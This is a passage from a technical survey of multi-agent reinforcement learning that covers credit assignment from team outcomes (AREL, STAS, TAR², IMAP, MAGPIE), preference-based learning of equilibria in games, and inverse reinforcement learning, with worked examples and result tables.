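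With only 50 labels from a simulated judge, the method raised the performance of a simulated two-legged walker from 21% to 66% of what an agent achieved with the true reward, and that of a four-legged robot from 38% to 83%. The benefit depended on the task and the learning algorithm. With a different algorithm, the walker improved only from 51% to 58%, and performance on a running task fell slightly. On two tasks in which a robot arm handled objects, one of the two versions of the method failed completely.

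Metcalf and colleagues trained and tested each agent in the same environment, so the experiments do not show how these rewards perform after the dynamics change. After such a change, the network might treat two actions as similar even though their consequences now differ. The agent could retrain the predictive part on new experience without new labels, but the rewards attached to the old descriptions might no longer fit.

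## Learning from one outcome shared by a team of agents

When several agents share one outcome, the learner must work out not only which steps contributed to it, but also which agents did.

### Training together and acting separately

In cooperative reinforcement learning, several agents act in the same environment and receive one reward for the whole team. Each agent $i$ picks an action $a_i$ based on its own observation $o_i$, which usually covers only part of the environment. A learner could treat the team as one large agent whose action combines everyone's choices, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with team size. Ten agents with six possible actions each have about 60 million joint actions. A central controller would also need constant contact with every agent.

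Most methods therefore use centralized training with decentralized execution. During training, the learner can use the observations and actions of the whole team, for example to train a critic, a network that estimates the team's future reward. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations.

A single score at the end of an episode doesn't show when the useful actions happened or which agents took them. If ten agents act for 100 steps, that score is the only feedback on 1,000 actions. An agent that stood still while its teammates won a battle gets the same credit as they do.

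Some standard methods divide credit among agents but don't address the delay between actions and reward. QMIX, for example, learns a Q-function for each agent and combines them so that the team's value never falls when one agent's value rises. Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025) note in *TAR2* that such methods do well when rewards are frequent, but their assumptions may fail when rewards are very sparse.

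### A task that succeeds only if both agents act

Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran (2022), in *Agent-Temporal Attention for Reward Redistribution in Episodic Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of two agents that can open a door only by pressing two buttons at the same time. Suppose each agent decides once, independently, whether to press. Let $A_i$ be 1 if agent $i$ presses and 0 otherwise, and let $p_i$ be the probability that it presses. The outcome is $Y = A_1A_2$, and the effect of agent 1's press on the chance of success is

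$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid A_1=1]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid A_1=0] = p_2 .$$

The same press is therefore worth 0.1 with a partner that presses 10% of the time and 0.9 with a partner that presses 90% of the time. The smaller effect is also much harder to measure. To get a standard error one-tenth the size of the effect, the agent must press in about 900 episodes with the first partner, compared with about 11 with the second.

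Least squares gives the same values. If the learner fits the outcome as a constant plus a reward for each agent's press, the best fit is

$$\hat Y = p_2A_1 + p_1A_2 - p_1p_2 .$$

When agent 1 presses half the time and agent 2 presses 10% of the time, agent 1 earns 0.1 for pressing and agent 2 earns 0.5. Each reward depends on how often the other agent pressed in the data, so it goes out of date as that agent learns.

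Even when each agent's action is credited correctly given what its partner does now, the team may not learn its best policy. Suppose each press also lowers the team's outcome by 0.3. If both agents press, the outcome is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, the best possible. If each agent starts out pressing 10% of the time, a press changes the expected outcome by 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, so both learn to stop. If they start at 90%, a press changes it by 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so both learn to keep pressing.

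Larger teams are harder to train if everyone must act. With ten agents that each press 30% of the time, one agent's press raises the chance of success by only $0.3^9$, or about 0.00002. If the ten agents form five pairs and any pair can open the door, the effect is about 0.21. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *Implicit Credit Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, generalize this to a class of one-decision tasks that combine "all of these must act" with "any of these is enough". They prove a lower limit on the combined strength of the agents' individual effects. The limit depends on the chance of success, how often agents act, and the size of the largest group that must act together, but not on team size.

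### Redistributing the team's return

Three methods extend return regression to teams. They all fit rewards whose sum predicts the team's outcome, but they divide that outcome differently:

| Method | What it divides the outcome between | How it divides it |
|---|---|---|
| AREL | Steps | Attention over time and agents, with one team reward per step |
| STAS | Steps and agents | Attention over time, then an estimate of each agent's Shapley value |
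| TAR² | Steps and agents | Positive weights for steps and for agents, each adding up to 1 |

AREL is the method of Xiao and colleagues. Its network first compares each agent's observations over time, using only the current and earlier steps, and then compares the agents with one another at each step. It adds up the results for all agents and turns the sum into a single reward $\hat r_t$. Because of this addition, swapping two identical agents doesn't change the reward, so what the network learns about one agent at a button also applies to the other. The loss for an episode is

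$$\frac1T\Big(Y-\sum_t \hat r_t\Big)^2 + \omega\,\mathrm{Var}_t(\hat r_t).$$

The second term favours rewards that vary little from step to step, much like the variance penalty in randomized return decomposition. If the rewards add up exactly to every episode's outcome, the best team policies stay the same, even with random dynamics.

However, AREL identifies only the steps when the team did well. If agent 1 does something useful while agent 2 wanders off, both receive the same reward for that step, and another method such as QMIX has to divide the credit. AREL still outperformed RUDDER, uniform redistribution and another attention method on three simulated tasks with 15 agents. On three StarCraft battle maps, it had the highest win rate on two and roughly tied for the highest on the third. In StarCraft, Xiao and colleagues weighted the learned reward at 0.8 and the original outcome at 0.2.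 On the map where they varied this weight, win rates were about 10% lower with the learned reward alone.

*STAS* (2023) also divides the outcome among the agents. Its network extracts information from earlier states and then estimates each agent's Shapley value, a way of sharing a joint payoff that comes from game theory. An agent's Shapley value is the average amount it adds when the agents join the team one at a time, taken over all possible orders. If both agents press their buttons, whoever joins second adds 1 and whoever joins first adds 0, so each gets 0.5. Crediting each agent with how much the outcome would fall without it would give both of them 1, which adds up to twice the outcome.

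The Shapley value of 0.5 applies to an episode in which both agents pressed. Unlike the 0.1 and 0.9 above, it doesn't depend on how often the partner usually presses, so it divides a success fairly but doesn't measure how much an agent would gain by pressing more often. An exact calculation has to consider every subset of the team, and 15 agents have 32,768 subsets, so STAS uses an approximation.

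TAR², the method of Kapoor and colleagues, builds on the networks of AREL and STAS. It gives agent $i$ at step $t$ the reward

$$r_{i,t} = w_{i,t}\,w_t\,Y, \qquad \sum_t w_t = 1,\qquad \sum_i w_{i,t}=1 \text{ for every } t.$$

The rewards therefore always add up to the outcome, even when the network's prediction is wrong. The weights depend on each agent's history and action, and on how the episode ended. The network learns to predict each agent's actions along with the outcome, which helps it represent what the agents were doing.

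The weights are positive, so every reward in an episode has the same sign as the outcome. A blunder in a winning game earns a small positive reward, and if a loss scores zero, every action in a lost game earns zero. Ordinary return regression doesn't have this restriction.

Kapoor and colleagues add these rewards to the original one and argue that this is a form of potential shaping, which would preserve the best policies. This claim seems too strong. The rewards of all agents together add up to the outcome, but one agent's rewards add up only to its share, which can depend on what the agent does. Suppose an agent can help the team earn 10 and receive a 50% share, or help it earn 9 and receive a 70% share. With the original reward included, the agent receives 10 + 5 = 15 in the first case and 9 + 6.3 = 15.3 in the second, so it gets more reward for the result that is worse for the team. The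 best policies would be preserved if each agent's share were the same in every episode.

TAR² reached higher returns than uniform redistribution, AREL and STAS on three simulated football tasks and three battles in SMACLite, a lightweight version of the StarCraft tasks. It also matched or beat training on hand-written dense rewards in the football tasks. Learning was less stable without information about how the episode ended, or when the rewards were not forced to add up to the outcome.

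### Ranking team episodes with IMAP

IMAP, the method of Bui and colleagues, learns from rankings of team episodes instead. The agents play with their current policies, and IMAP stores each finished episode with its outcome. It then pairs episodes with different outcomes and labels the better one as preferred. In a win-or-lose task, each pair contains one win and one loss. With graded scores, one episode in each pair scores above the running median and the other below it.

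IMAP does not learn a reward directly. It gives each agent a local Q-function $q_i(o_i,a_i)$ and a local value function $v_i(o_i)$, and combines them with shared weights:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,q_i(o_i,a_i),\qquad V(s)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,v_i(o_i),\qquad \alpha_i\ge0,\quad \sum_i\alpha_i=1 .$$

For deterministic dynamics, Chen and colleagues wrote each reward as a Q-value minus the value of the next state. IMAP defines each agent's reward as the same kind of difference, or residual, where $o_i'$ is the agent's next observation:

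$$r_i=q_i(o_i,a_i)-\gamma\,v_i(o_i'),\qquad \hat R=\sum_i\alpha_i\,r_i .$$

The team reward $\hat R$ is the weighted average of the agents' rewards. IMAP trains the Q-functions and weights with the Bradley–Terry loss, so that the preferred episode has the higher total team reward, and adds a small penalty on squared rewards.

The value functions need a training rule of their own, because the ranking alone doesn't say how to divide a reward between $q_i$ and $v_i$. IMAP minimises the average of

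$$e^{x}-x-1,\qquad x=\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\beta},$$

over stored states and actions. This makes $V$ a soft maximum of the Q-values, somewhere between their average and the largest of them. If two actions are equally common in the data and have Q-values of 1 and 0, then $V$ is about 0.62 at $\beta=1$.

IMAP then holds the learned functions fixed and updates the policies. It trains a separate central critic on the team reward and estimates each agent's advantage from that agent's rewards and the critic's predictions. Each agent updates its policy with PPO, using its advantage multiplied by $\alpha_i$. The weighted advantages add up to the team's advantage at every step. The agents collect new episodes with their updated policies, and the process repeats.

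*O-MAPL* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025), an earlier method by the same researchers that learns from a fixed set of preferences, introduced the combination of local Q- and value functions, linear mixing, residual rewards and soft maximum for teams. Linear mixing keeps the preference objective free of false optima when the learner adjusts only the Q-functions or only the weights. A two-layer mixing network would not.

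O-MAPL trains each agent to imitate its recorded actions, with more weight on those taken when the team's Q-value was high compared with the team's value function. The weight at each step is the same for all agents. IMAP replaces this imitation with PPO updates that use separate credit for each agent, and it collects new data as it learns.

The labels also come from different sources. O-MAPL ranked trajectories by the quality of the dataset they came from, or used the language model GPT-4o to compare them, whereas IMAP compares recorded outcomes. With 2,000 pairs labelled by dataset quality, O-MAPL won 53.7% of StarCraft battles between two teams of ten units from the Protoss faction. A two-stage method, which first fitted a reward and then trained a policy, won 40.6%. With GPT-4o's labels, O-MAPL won 61.1% and the two-stage method won 52.5%.

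### How closely local updates follow the team reward

Giving each agent its own advantage is risky because one agent's action can change the rewards that others earn later, and an agent that looks only at its own rewards may ignore this effect. In a task with a single decision, there are no later rewards to change, and Bui and colleagues prove that the expected local updates exactly match the update for the whole team.

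In longer tasks, the match depends on how well each value function fits its Q-function. Suppose agent 1 moves agent 2 into a better position. The value of agent 2's next observation rises, and because IMAP subtracts that value, agent 2's reward for the current step falls. Agent 2's later Q-values also rise. If $v_2$ equals the average of $q_2$ under the current policy, the two changes cancel on average, so agent 1 misses nothing by ignoring agent 2's rewards. Any credit for helping must then come from agent 1's own Q-function.

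The error in state $s$ is

$$e_i(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a_i\sim\pi_i}\big[q_i(o_i,a_i)\big]-v_i(o_i).$$

A constant error does no harm because no action can change it. What matters is $\varepsilon$, the largest difference between an agent's errors in any two states at the same step. Let $g$ be the direction of the combined local updates, and let $\nabla\hat J$ be the direction that increases the expected total of the learned team reward fastest. Bui and colleagues prove that

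$$\lVert g-\nabla\hat J\rVert\le\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^t .$$

The norm measures the largest error in predicted improvement for a policy change of a fixed size. At $\gamma=0.99$, the sum is about 17 for 20 steps and approaches 99 as episodes get longer. The bound doesn't grow with the number of agents.

The soft maximum usually creates some error of this kind. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with equal probability, and its value function equals the soft maximum at $\beta=1$. If the Q-values are 1 and 0 in one state, the error there is 0.50 − 0.62 = −0.12. If the Q-values are 2 and 0 in another state, the error is 1.00 − 1.43 = −0.43. The two errors differ by about 0.31, which gives a bound of about 2.7 for a 20-step episode.

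No constant smaller than one half works in general. In the worst case, agent 1 makes the only choice, but all the learned reward for that choice appears in agent 2's functions. Agent 1's local update is then zero, even though its choice determines the learned return.

The theorem also assumes that each advantage includes all later rewards in full. In the experiments, IMAP gave less weight to distant rewards and relied partly on the central critic. Bui and colleagues derive an exact formula for this case, in which the gap also depends on how much the critic differs from each agent's value function.

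### When the learned team reward differs from the outcome

Even a perfect match between $g$ and $\nabla\hat J$ would not guarantee more wins, because the theorem compares the local updates with the learned team reward, which IMAP fits only to the order of the outcomes.

The two-button example shows how these can differ. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the learned team rewards for each agent's press. In every pair with a winner, both agents pressed in the better episode and at least one didn't in the other, so any positive $u_1$ and $u_2$ rank all these pairs correctly. This works only because IMAP drops ties. If ties were included, no fixed rewards for the two presses could match the ranking, as in the earlier case where only AC won.

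If agent 1 pressed half the time and agent 2 pressed 10% of the time, the first updates raise $u_2$ only 1.8 times as fast as $u_1$, although the effect of agent 2's press on success is five times as large. With error-free labels and no penalty on large rewards, further training brings the ratio closer to 1. Suppose it ends with $u_1=u_2=1$. The learned objective is then $p_1+p_2$, while the true chance of success is $p_1p_2$:

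| Agent 1 presses | Agent 2 presses | Learned objective | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45% | 0.90 | 20% |
| 90% | 10% | 1.00 | 9% |
| 100% | 100% | 2.00 | 100% |

Both objectives have the same best policy, but moving from the first row to the second raises the learned objective and more than halves the chance of success.

Bui and colleagues state a calibration condition that would prevent this. Let $\hat J(\theta)$ be the learned objective for policy parameters $\theta$, and $J^*(\theta)$ the true expected outcome. The learned objective must be close to a rescaled version of the true one, both before and after an update $\Delta$:

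$$\big|\hat J(\vartheta)-a\,J^*(\vartheta)-b\big|\le\varepsilon_{\text{out}}\qquad\text{for }\vartheta=\theta\text{ and }\vartheta=\theta+\Delta,$$

with the same constants $a>0$ and $b$ in both cases. It follows that

$$a\big(J^*(\theta+\Delta)-J^*(\theta)\big)\ \ge\ g^\top\Delta-\varepsilon_{\text{credit}}\lVert\Delta\rVert-\frac L2\lVert\Delta\rVert^2-2\,\varepsilon_{\text{out}} .$$

The first term on the right is the improvement predicted from the local updates. The next two terms subtract the possible error in local credit, $\varepsilon_{\text{credit}}$, and the effect of curvature, where $L$ limits how fast the gradient of the learned objective can change. The last term allows for the mismatch with the true outcome. If the right-hand side is positive, the update is certain to improve the true expected outcome.

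In the button example, moving from the first row to the second raises the learned objective by 0.1 but lowers the true one, so $\varepsilon_{\text{out}}$ must be more than 0.05 for any $a$ and $b$. Subtracting it twice cancels the 0.1 gain, so the condition correctly gives no guarantee.

Checking the condition requires knowing the true expected outcome of both policies, and Bui and colleagues leave calibration to future work. They tried a related test on four small tasks in which four agents each act once. In all 180 cases with a trained reward model, the local updates pointed in a direction that would improve the true outcome, but the test could confirm this in only six, and even those used a scale computed from the true outcome.

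### Results on team tasks

Bui and colleagues tested IMAP on nine StarCraft scenarios from the SMACv2 benchmark and four tasks from MAMuJoCo. The StarCraft agents received only +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. In MAMuJoCo, several agents jointly control one simulated body (HalfCheetah has six agents, for example), and they received only the total return at the end of the episode. Each method trained for 10 million steps with five random seeds.

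The table gives average win rates for StarCraft and average returns for MAMuJoCo. MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, trains directly on the final outcome here. The direct-reward baseline uses the same kind of outcome comparisons as IMAP but predicts a team reward without Q- and value functions. The last two columns show IMAP with the same team advantage for every agent and with separate local advantages.

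| Task | MAPPO | Direct reward | IMAP, team advantage | IMAP, local advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss, 5 against 5 | 0.0% | 27.0% | 43.5% | 44.0% |
| Protoss, 10 against 10 | 0.0% | 21.4% | 31.7% | 33.6% |
| Terran, 10 against 11 | 0.0% | 14.7% | 17.5% | 19.7% |
| Zerg, 5 against 5 | 18.5% | 25.8% | 38.5% | 42.1% |
| Hopper | 189 | 296 | 296 | 361 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,824 | 2,479 | 3,329 | 3,854 |
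| Reacher | −489 | −358 | −317 | −182 |

IMAP with local advantages had the highest average on all 13 tasks. In StarCraft, most of its lead over the direct-reward baseline came from the Q- and value functions. Local advantages added 0.5 to 3.7 percentage points, which is small compared with the variation between seeds, but the gain appeared in all nine scenarios. They helped more on Hopper and Reacher.

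The Q- and value functions also ranked new episodes more accurately. On 2,000 pairs of Hopper episodes that neither model was trained on, IMAP's reward model ranked 89% of the pairs correctly, compared with 81% for the direct reward. But IMAP performs extra updates to train its value functions, and each method collected its own data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward's form.

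These experiments can't settle whether ranking works better than regression, because the direct-reward baseline also learns from rankings and none of the other baselines fits per-step rewards to returns. A smaller experiment on SMACLite makes that comparison. The agents received the total return at the end of each episode, and the table gives average returns over five seeds:

| Scenario | MAPPO | AREL | STAS | TAR² | IMAP |
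|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Stalkers against one Spine Crawler | 3.43 | 9.40 | 9.95 | 13.24 | 13.64 |
| Three Stalkers against five Zealots | 4.42 | 7.61 | 9.22 | 9.60 | 9.98 |
| Three Stalkers and five Zealots | 8.45 | 19.15 | 19.82 | 19.91 | 19.75 |

IMAP had the highest average in the first two scenarios, and TAR² had the highest in the third. In all three, the difference between them was smaller than the standard deviation across IMAP's seeds. Both did much better than training on the final return alone, but the results give little reason to prefer ranking to regression when the outcome is a graded score.

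### Changing local credit without changing the team reward

The outcome can determine at most the team's total reward, which can be divided among the agents in many ways. Suppose two agents have equal weights and observe the same state. Adding 1 to agent 1's Q-value for every action in that state and subtracting 1 from agent 2's leaves the team reward and every episode's learned return unchanged, so both versions fit the ranking equally well. But agent 1 receives more credit for earlier actions that lead to the state, and agent 2 receives less.

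Bui and colleagues tested this in a relay where two agents take turns making four decisions. A random cue determines the correct action for each decision, and the team succeeds only if all four actions are correct. In ten trained models, they kept the policies and the critic fixed and shifted the agents' functions without changing the team reward in any state.

Shifting only the Q-functions moved the local updates 19 times as far as shifting the Q- and value functions together, exactly as the theory predicts for the settings used in training. When both functions shift together, the errors $e_i$ don't change, and the remaining effect comes only from the reliance on the central critic. In a separate check of 440 saved models, the gap between the local updates and the learned objective never exceeded 26% of the theoretical bound.

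Such shifts can also reverse the direction of learning. In the one-step tasks with four agents, the update direction pointed away from the true objective in 122 of 480 cases, most of which included an artificial shift. The learned team return did not change in any of the 480. Ordinary training does not necessarily produce such extreme divisions of credit, but checking how well the team reward ranks episodes would not detect them.

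### A separate judge for each agent

If one outcome isn't enough to tell which agents earned it, a designer can collect more information. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, August 2026) assigns each agent its own teacher, which may be a person or a program. The teacher compares two segments of team behaviour and chooses the one in which its agent did its job better. This suits teams whose members have different roles, since a judge of the whole team would have to weigh attackers, defenders and supporters at once.

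MAGPIE fits a separate reward function to each teacher's choices with the Bradley–Terry loss, then trains the team with QMIX on the sum of these rewards. As the policies improve, it collects new comparisons and recalculates the rewards of stored experience. It also adds a penalty when the segment that one teacher prefers has a lower total reward for the whole team than the other segment.

Mu and colleagues prove that maximising the summed reward leads to a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can improve the team's expected return by changing its own policy alone. The proof requires two strong assumptions. First, each teacher must prefer the segment from an agent's new policy exactly when that policy raises the team's expected return. Teachers can't reliably do this in a random environment, because a single segment may be lucky or unlucky. Second, when a change improves one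 agent's reward, any resulting loss to the others must be smaller than the gain. The penalty makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

A Nash equilibrium can also be a poor result. In the version of the button task where each press reduces the reward by 0.3, it is an equilibrium for both agents never to press, because if one never presses, the other can only lower the reward by pressing. The team then gets 0 instead of 0.4.

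With imperfect reward functions, the guarantee weakens. If each agent's learned reward is off by at most $\epsilon_r$ per step, then in an equilibrium of the learned rewards for $n$ agents, no agent can raise the sum of the true individual rewards by more than

$$\frac{2n\,\epsilon_r}{1-\gamma}$$

by changing its policy alone. For three agents with an error of 0.01 and $\gamma=0.99$, this allows a gain of up to 6 points in discounted return.

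Mu and colleagues tested MAGPIE on three small simulated tasks. In one, three agents had to spread out over three landmarks. In another, a speaker that knew the destination had to guide a listener that could move. Over five seeds, MAGPIE performed about as well as QMIX trained on the true reward, though it learned slightly more slowly and finished slightly lower on the landmark task. They report that MAGPIE also performed about as well as QMIX on a simulated mobile-phone production line.

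The teachers in the landmark and speaker tasks were programs with hand-written rules for each role, based on quantities such as distance to a landmark, collisions and whether the speaker sent the right signal. The programs could therefore judge behaviour long before the final result, and their rules already specified what each agent was supposed to do. A program that has only the team's final score can't provide such labels, so MAGPIE avoids dividing one outcome among the agents but requires someone to write a rule, or find a judge, for each of them.

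## When other agents adapt or have their own aims

Teammates share one outcome, but other agents often have their own aims. A chess opponent wants the learner to lose, and other drivers want to reach their own destinations. Such agents may also change their behaviour as they learn.

### How a reward can record an opponent's habits

To a single learner, the other agents are part of the dynamics. But they can change their policies while the rules of the task stay the same, which makes the environment non-stationary.

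Suppose a learner plays rock-paper-scissors, with one round per episode, and scores 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Its opponent plays rock 80% of the time, paper 10% and scissors 10%. The last column gives the averages if the opponent later plays scissors 80% of the time and the other two moves 10% each:

| Learner's move | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Average now | Average later |
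|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.7 | 0 |

If the learner fits a reward to its own move alone, least squares gives paper 0.7, rock 0 and scissors −0.7. Ranking the rounds gives the same order. A round with paper scores higher than a round with rock 73% of the time and lower only 10% of the time. Both methods put paper first, although nothing in the rules favours it. Once the opponent switches to scissors, paper becomes the worst choice.

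The learner can refit its reward to recent rounds, but only after losing some of them. An opponent that adapts just as quickly can keep changing its strategy before the learner has adjusted to the last change.

### Rewards for joint moves

The learner can avoid this problem by fitting a reward $R(a,b)$ to each combination of its own move $a$ and the opponent's move $b$. If the opponent plays $b$ with probability $\nu(b)$, the average score for $a$ is

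$$\sum_b \nu(b)\,R(a,b).$$

The nine rewards in the table don't depend on the opponent's habits. If those habits change, the learner only has to update $\nu$ and recalculate the averages.

This requires data that record the opponent's moves and include the relevant combinations. If the learner plays 1,000 rounds against the original opponent, choosing its moves at random, it sees each of the three combinations in which the opponent plays rock about 267 times and each of the other six about 33 times. If it always plays paper, it sees only three of the nine. Larger games need far more data, since five players with three moves each have 243 combinations.

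A learner that can't see the opponent's moves could still work out the joint rewards by comparing its averages against several opponents with different, known habits. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, study a related problem in economics, where a researcher infers a firm's payoffs from its choices. With $M$ states, $B$ possible combinations of rivals' moves and no restrictions on the payoffs, the researcher must observe the firm against at least

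$$\left\lceil \frac{MB-1}{M-1} \right\rceil$$

different rival policies. For ten states and three rival moves, that is four.

The policies must also differ enough. Rivals that enter a market with probabilities of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 count as three policies but reveal little. Differences ten times smaller require about 100 times as much data, or 10,000 times as much if the payoff depends on two rivals jointly. In Liu and Lin's data on U.S. airlines, Southwest was active in 95% of the quarterly route records that included both it and American, so the data contained little evidence of how American's payoffs would change without Southwest.

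### Nash equilibrium

A learner that can't count on its opponents' habits may look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can raise its own return by deviating alone. Write $J_i(\pi)$ for player $i$'s expected return and $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of everyone else. The Nash gap adds up the players' largest possible gains:

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = \sum_i \Big(\max_{\pi_i'} J_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}) - J_i(\pi)\Big).$$

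The gap is zero in an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, this happens only when both players choose each move a third of the time. If the learner always plays paper against the original opponent, the gap is 1.7, because the learner can't do better but the opponent could raise its average from −0.7 to 1 by always playing scissors.

Data from good play alone can't confirm an equilibrium, because they don't show what a deviation would earn. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove this with two small games. One player chooses up or down and wants a high score, while the other chooses left or right and wants a low one:

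| Moves | Score in game 1 | Score in game 2 | In the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up, left | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Up, right | 1 | 0 | No |
| Down, left | 0 | 1 | No |
| Down, right | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |

The equilibrium is up and left in game 1, and down and right in game 2. The data contain both equilibria, but each recorded round scores 0.5 in either game, so exact scores help no more than preferences. For any pair of policies, the Nash gaps in the two games add up to 1, so the learner's choice has a gap of at least 0.5 in one of them.

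When an agent learns alone, a pessimistic method such as OPAC needs good data coverage of only the best policy. That isn't enough in a game, because whether the recorded behaviour is an equilibrium depends on what each player would gain by switching to strategies missing from the data.

### Covering the deviations of one player at a time

Zhang and colleagues show that the learner doesn't need data on everything the players could do together. Write $U(\pi)$ for the remaining uncertainty about the rewards and dynamics that players would encounter under $\pi$, and $\pi^*$ for an equilibrium. They compare three levels of coverage:

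| Coverage | Uncertainty that must be small | Enough to find an approximate equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Single-policy | $U(\pi^*)$ | No |
| Unilateral | $\max_{i,\pi_i} U(\pi_i,\pi^*_{-i})$ | Yes |
| Uniform | $\max_\pi U(\pi)$ | Yes, but often impractical |

Unilateral coverage includes the equilibrium and every case in which only one player deviates from it. In a one-round game with ten players and six moves each, an equilibrium without randomness has only 50 such deviations, out of about 60 million joint moves. Rock-paper-scissors doesn't allow this reduction because its equilibrium uses every move, so unilateral coverage includes all nine combinations.

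The proof assumes that rewards and dynamics depend linearly on known features, and that each player has its own preference labels, which follow the Bradley–Terry model. For each candidate set of policies, the algorithm calculates a low estimate of what every player earns and a high estimate of what that player could earn by deviating. It then chooses the policies with the smallest total difference. Policies therefore look stable only if the data rule out large gains from deviating. The Nash gap of the result $\hat\pi$ is at most

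$$C\,\max_{i,\pi_i} U(\pi_i,\pi^*_{-i}),$$

where $C$ depends on the number of features, the length of the episode and the number of players.

If every joint move has a separate feature, comparisons can't reduce the $U$ in the bound to zero, because adding a constant to all rewards leaves the labels unchanged. Measuring the uncertainty relative to a reference move should fix the bound, since the Nash gap depends only on differences between rewards.

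Regression needs similar coverage. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, fit numerical rewards by least squares in one-round games and still assume that the data cover deviations. They point out that one can't check the usual condition, coverage of deviations from an equilibrium, without already knowing the equilibrium. They instead require the data to cover deviations from a known reference policy, and penalise players for moving away from it. The method finds an equilibrium of the penalised game, which may not be an equilibrium of the original game. Their error bound also grows exponentially with the number of players unless the penalty becomes stronger.

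Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) note in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* that preference data must compare trajectories that differ in the features that determine the reward, whereas a dataset with a reward at every step doesn't need to. Return regression has a similar requirement, because it must separate the steps' contributions using only their totals. The requirement therefore comes mainly from labelling whole episodes, although comparisons also lose any constant shared by all the returns.

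An agent that collects its own data can deliberately try the missing deviations. Mu and colleagues analyse a procedure in which one agent at a time tries a new policy while its teammates keep theirs, and its teacher compares the results.

### Experiments with different mixtures of data

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of coverage, using labels simulated from true returns. They mixed episodes from four sources: trained experts, experts with one partly trained "rookie" among them, teams of rookies, and agents that moved at random. The table gives average returns for three tasks. In Spread, agents cover landmarks without colliding. In Reference, each agent knows only the other's destination and must communicate it. In Overcooked, two agents prepare and serve dishes.

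| Experts / one rookie / all rookies / random | Spread | Reference | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% / 25% / 25% / 25% | −21.2 | −18.9 | 238.9 |
| 50% / 25% / 0% / 25% | −21.0 | −18.8 | 221.8 |
| 75% / 0% / 0% / 25% | −21.0 | −18.8 | 35.3 |
| 100% / 0% / 0% / 0% | −21.0 | −29.0 | 3.4 |

In Overcooked, replacing a third of the expert episodes with episodes containing one rookie raised the return from 35.3 to 221.8. In Reference, adding random behaviour was enough to raise the return. Mixing the data made almost no difference in Spread. In Tag, where agents chase a moving target, the quality of the data mattered more than its variety.

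These results support collecting varied behaviour but are weak evidence for the theorem about equilibria. The agents trained as teams with a shared value function, and even the fleeing target in Tag followed a fixed policy. A single rookie also covers only some of the ways an agent could deviate. The theory uses rewards for joint moves, but the practical reward network took the state and one agent's action.

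Zhang and colleagues also rewarded agents for choosing actions that were common in the data. Without this, the return fell to zero in Overcooked and from 28.9 to 4.1 in Tag. Penalising sudden changes in reward between neighbouring steps helped in Spread and Reference but not in the other two tasks. In Spread, the learned policies clearly beat random behaviour with four agents but did worse than random with seven.

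### What equilibrium behaviour leaves undetermined

In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, a single score describes both players' aims. In other games, the learner needs a score for each player or has to infer their rewards from their behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning.

*On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) studies the feasible rewards, meaning all the reward functions that would make the observed behaviour an equilibrium. It uses the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. In one version, each hunter gets 3 if both choose stag, 1 if both choose hare, and 0 if they choose differently. Both "stag, stag" and "hare, hare" are equilibria.

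An observer who sees only "stag, stag" learns that neither hunter would gain by switching to hare alone. The rewards when the other hunter chooses hare could be anything. For example, the observer might conclude that both hunters get 2 for "stag, stag", −1 for "hare, hare" and 0 otherwise. This explains the observed behaviour, but it makes stag always the better choice, so "hare, hare" is no longer an equilibrium. If the other hunter later switches to hare, an agent trained on this reward will keep choosing stag and get 0 instead of 1.

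Freihaut and Ramponi then consider players who choose better actions more often but sometimes choose others. Their model adds a bonus for randomness with weight $\lambda$. In a one-round game, a player who chooses $a$ with probability $\mu(a)$ reveals

$$\sum_b \nu(b)\,R(a,b) = \lambda\log\mu(a) + \text{constant}.$$

The left-hand side is the same average as in rock-paper-scissors. At $\lambda=1$, a player facing the original opponent would choose paper about 57% of the time, rock 28% and scissors 14%. We can infer from these frequencies that paper is worth 0.7 more than rock on average, but a reward of 0.7 for paper against every move would fit them equally well.

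Extra assumptions can remove this ambiguity. If the game is zero-sum and each reward is the sum of a part for the player's own move and a part for the opponent's, the reward is identifiable up to a constant. But rock-paper-scissors doesn't have this form. The best additive fit to its nine results gives every move a reward of zero, so it captures none of the wins or losses. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) gives another condition for a unique reward, which depends on whether the observed equilibrium provides enough independent equations.

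More varied behaviour can also make rewards easier to infer. According to *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), observing each agent in two groups with different partners can, under certain conditions, determine rewards up to a constant.

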